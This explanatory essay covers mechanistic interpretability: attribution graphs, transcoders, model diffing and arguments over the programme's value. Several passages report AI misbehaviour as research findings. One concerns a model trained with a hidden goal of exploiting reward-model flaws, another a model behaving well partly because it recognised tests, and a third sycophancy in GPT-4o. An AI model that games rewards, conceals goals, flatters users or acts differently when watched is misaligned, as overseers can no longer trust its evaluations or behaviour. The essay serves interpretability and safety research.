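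Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. After choosing the groups and their labels, they set the activations of each group in turn to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made Haiku answer with something other than a capital.

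They then asked the same question about Oakland and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the answer depends on a representation of the state, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California.

Other methods give similar results. Arora and colleagues found a similar circuit among the neurons of a Llama model. *MicroLens* (2026) repeated the swap with the Jacobian lens, which doesn't need a transcoder. "Texas" was readable at the word "Dallas" from layer 6. At the end of the prompt, it appeared at layer 23, three layers before "Austin", as expected if the model worked in two steps.

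Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested Gemma-2-2B on 100 questions that require an intermediate step, which was a US state in half of them and a country in the other half. They had a language model sort the features in the attribution graphs into groups, and it found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of the graphs. Suppressing that group lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activations raised it.

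The experiments test the individual arrows in a graph less strictly. The Anthropic researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and reported the layer where the change had the greatest effect. Their procedure also holds the layers before that one at altered values, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

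### How much do the graphs leave out?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successful cases, and even those describe only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come directly from error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. Completeness is more lenient because it doesn't account for how errors build up. If every node gets 90% of its input from non-error nodes, completeness is 0.9, but only 0.9³, or 73%, of the influence along three-step paths starts with the prompt.

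Ameisen and colleagues chose one graph as representative of their 18-layer model. It had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37.

These scores have improved only slightly in 2026. In November, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a cross-layer transcoder for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base. It activates exactly 360 features per token but learns how to divide them among the layers. Over 100 prompts, it had an average replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness of 0.902, compared with 0.589 and 0.897 for the kind of transcoder Anthropic had used, and it had 20% fewer active features. About 38% of the influence on the output still started at error nodes, and in some of the middle layers the features left roughly 40% of the variation in the MLP's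 output unexplained.

The unexplained part can matter a great deal. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, in a related method built on autoencoder features, removing the error nodes severely disrupts the model. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a request to write malware, disguised with scrambled spelling. Haiku refused it, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal.

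Fixing the attention patterns also prevents the graph from showing why a head attended to one word and not another. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it took the letter B from the correct option, but not how it had recognised 1945 as correct. The method likewise misses the main step of the induction circuit, which is finding the earlier position to copy from.

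Researchers have begun to fill this gap. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so researchers can attribute it to pairs of features, one at each position. A team at Fudan University has also built replacement models that cover attention as well as the MLPs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, which is much smaller than the leading commercial models.

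Labelling one of the graphs by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, whereas the automatic method of Patel and colleagues costs between 3 and 61 cents. The groups it found did at least as well as groups made by people on their two interpretability tests, but its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture the known structure. *ADAG* (2026) automates both the grouping and the descriptions for graphs made of neurons.

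### Does the model take the same steps?

A graph with no error nodes could still describe the wrong steps, because the transcoder learns to match the MLPs' outputs and may calculate them differently. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the replacement model and the original. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but agreed much less over many layers, especially in size. They also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a good guide to which connections to test but can't replace the tests.

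Cross-layer features can also misrepresent how a model builds up a signal. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features activated one another. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer that wrote directly to later layers. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the model itself builds up the signal layer by layer, the graph is wrong about how it does so. The transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained has fewer than one active feature per token in the last layer, because features from earlier layers help reconstruct that layer's output.

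Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, an outside replication, confirmed that cross-layer transcoders can find interesting structure. It also reported signs that different kinds of replacement model may split the same mechanism into different parts.

### From one prompt to every prompt

Bushnaq and colleagues, who built attribution graphs from their weight components, point out that one can't calculate a model's output from such a graph alone. The graph records how much one node influenced another, whereas a computational graph would also contain the rule that turns the first node's value into the second's.

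Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.5 to a position that holds the value 4, so it adds 2 to a later feature. The attribution graph records this contribution as an edge of 2. If a change in the prompt's wording lowers the attention weight to 0.1, the head adds only 0.4. The graph doesn't represent how the attention weight is computed, so finding the new attention weight requires running the original model again.

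Gradient-based attributions can also be misleading on the original prompt. An attention head that gives nearly all its attention to one word barely responds to small changes in its input. This makes the input appear unimportant, even though removing it entirely might redirect the head to a different word.

A description valid for all inputs would need to include the rules, such as those for attention. It would also have to replace the error terms with something that works on new prompts, and cover features that are inactive on one prompt but matter on another.

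Transcoders provide part of this, because their features are directly connected through the residual stream by virtual weights that are the same on every prompt. But with millions of features, many of the largest virtual weights are interference between features that are never active together. To reduce this interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied the weight from each feature s to each feature t by the average of a_s·a_t over many texts, divided by the average of a_t, where a_s and a_t are the features' activations. This removed many meaningless connections, but it also hides inhibition. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names switch off features for being unable to answer a question. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight between them is zero.

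This work comes closest to a general description for the addition of two numbers below 100, because the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 problems. On 36 + 59, one group of features responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Another group estimates the size of the sum, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit but ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9.

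A mathematical argument explains why the model needs features for pairs of digits, instead of going straight from the numbers to the sum. With attention fixed, a feature's total input is a contribution g(a) from the first number plus a contribution h(b) from the second. It follows that

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

Suppose a single step adds a contribution from each number and activates a feature when the total exceeds a threshold. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both totals must exceed the threshold. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also exceed it, and the feature would respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 as well. No single step of this kind can therefore detect the sum, whatever the prompt.

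Few subjects allow such complete checks. Even in arithmetic, the team mislabelled features when they had only examples from ordinary text, mistaking one that detects a 6 and a 9 for one that detects sums ending in 5. They expect the problem to be worse for subjects such as refusals, where no one can list all the cases.

### What did training change?

Model diffing looks for features or circuits that differ between two versions of a model, usually before and after fine-tuning. It could in principle determine whether an update to billions of weights produces a few new functions or many. In practice, the method can produce apparent differences that don't exist in the models.

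One common tool is the crosscoder, which learns a single list of features for both models but gives each feature a separate vector in each:

x_A ≈ Σ f_i u_i and x_B ≈ Σ f_i v_i

Here x_A and x_B are the two models' activations on the same text, and f_i is the activation of feature i. If u_i is close to zero and v_i is not, the feature appears to exist only in model B.

Training penalises long vectors in order to keep the number of active features low, and this can produce false differences. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and the concept it stands for has strength s in one of the models. The crosscoder then chooses the length b that minimises

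(s − b)² + λb

For a concept of strength s, the best vector length is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, a concept with strength 1 in the fine-tuned model gets a vector of length 0.7. If the same concept has strength 0.25 in the original model, its vector there has length 0. The concept looks new, although fine-tuning only made it stronger.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues found this error in 2025 when they compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. Their crosscoder also sometimes learned two features, one for each model, for a concept that both models shared. Both errors exaggerate how much fine-tuning changed the model. They reduced the errors by limiting the number of active features directly, instead of penalising long vectors. Some features still seemed specific to the chat model, including several related to refusals.

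*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) leaves the original model in place and learns features only for what a reasoning model adds to it. The attribution graphs contain the prompt, the added features and the output, and the original model only connects them. In the graphs for the word "Wait", which reasoning models write when they reconsider, much of the influence on the added features came directly from the words in the text rather than from other added features. Earlier uses of words like "Wait" also made another "Wait" more likely, apparently through the original model's induction circuit. At least for this behaviour, training seems to have added features that depend mostly on what the original model already computed.

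Lindsey and colleagues found both a shared change and a separate one in a model with a hidden goal. Other researchers had trained the model on fictional documents about flaws in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. After further training that rewarded it for exploiting some of these flaws, the model began to exploit others as well. A feature for the flaws was active in all 100 test dialogues between a user and an assistant, but in only 1 of the same 100 texts without the dialogue format.

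This feature and a few related ones affected several behaviours. The model tended to end its poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing these features lowered the probability of starting such a verse from about 48% to 12%. When the model answered a question about law schools, suppressing them lowered the share of replies that urged the user to call the emergency services from 42% to 6%. The habit of adding chocolate to recipes depended mainly on other features, which connected recipes directly to chocolate. Training had therefore changed a mechanism shared by several behaviours, but had also taught at least one of them separately.

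None of these results gives a reliable count of the changes. As future work, Bushnaq and colleagues propose connecting the weights to the functions more directly, by expressing each training step in terms of a model's weight components. This could show whether a step strengthened existing components, weakened them or added something new. They have no results yet.

### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

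Circuit analysis can show that a mechanism is present. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs", and the California swap shows that its mechanism exists even if the graph omits most of what Haiku does. The model with the hidden goal is an encouraging case for safety because training had penalised it for mentioning the flaws, so asking it about them would have revealed little. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and an auditor might not.

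Developers have also used internal evidence in safety assessments. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic reported that features related to fake or suspicious content had become more active on its tests during training. When the company suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested, which its answers alone might not have revealed.

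Showing that a model has no harmful mechanism is much harder. An attribution graph normally includes only active features, so a mechanism that responds to a rare trigger won't appear until someone uses the trigger. Even then, the mechanism could be hidden in the error nodes or attention patterns, or the researcher could overlook it. Patel and colleagues had a language model screen 1,000 labelled graphs for anything interesting. It selected 10 for people to review, and they found two worth reporting. This kind of screening is useful for finding discoveries, but no one knows how many interesting graphs it missed.

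An explanation can be accurate on average and still miss a harmful mechanism. Suppose it matches the model perfectly except on one input in a million, where the KL divergence is 20. The average divergence is only 0.00002, yet those inputs may be the dangerous ones. To rule out a harmful mechanism, an explanation would have to cover every input on which harm is possible and bound what the unexplained part of the network could do. Parameter decomposition at least accounts for all the weights it divides up, but removing components it treats as unneeded can still change the output drastically if an adversary chooses which ones to remove.

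Narrow negative claims are easier to support than broad ones. A researcher can ablate a feature to show that one answer doesn't depend on it, but this doesn't show that the model lacks the ability the feature represents, because another circuit may be able to perform the same function.

### Is the programme worth pursuing?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability isn't worth pursuing, at least on its present scale. They compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking molecules. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes. An explanation that a person could follow would have to be vastly shorter, so it would leave out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

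Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field's record is poor. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one ability in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. They found components that seemed responsible for it, but these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, and use them to detect and change traits such as honesty.

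The argument about rare cases is a serious objection to any claim that a model contains nothing harmful. It is a weaker objection to an explanation of a single answer, which doesn't have to compress the whole model. The explanation tested in the California swap needed only a few groups of features, and it correctly predicted the effect of changing them.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to such doubts by arguing that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are deterministic and people built them. Interpretability has also helped improve models. For instance, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers.

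Potts concedes, however, that interpretability has no success story in safety yet. When an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, no one used circuit analysis to find or fix the problem. Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing to assess a model's risks today, while investing in interpretability for when such tests are no longer enough.

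According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a project that year in which some DeepMind researchers still worked on attribution graphs with Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the DeepMind team published that December, proposes choosing tasks with measurable results and trying simple methods before complicated ones.

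By that standard, an attribution graph is worth making if it helps with a task more than methods that take less work, even if the graph is incomplete. Someone investigating why a model gave one strange answer may find it useful, because they can use it to choose which features to suppress and then immediately check whether the answer changes. A company deciding whether a model is safe to release has no such test for mechanisms that nobody has found.
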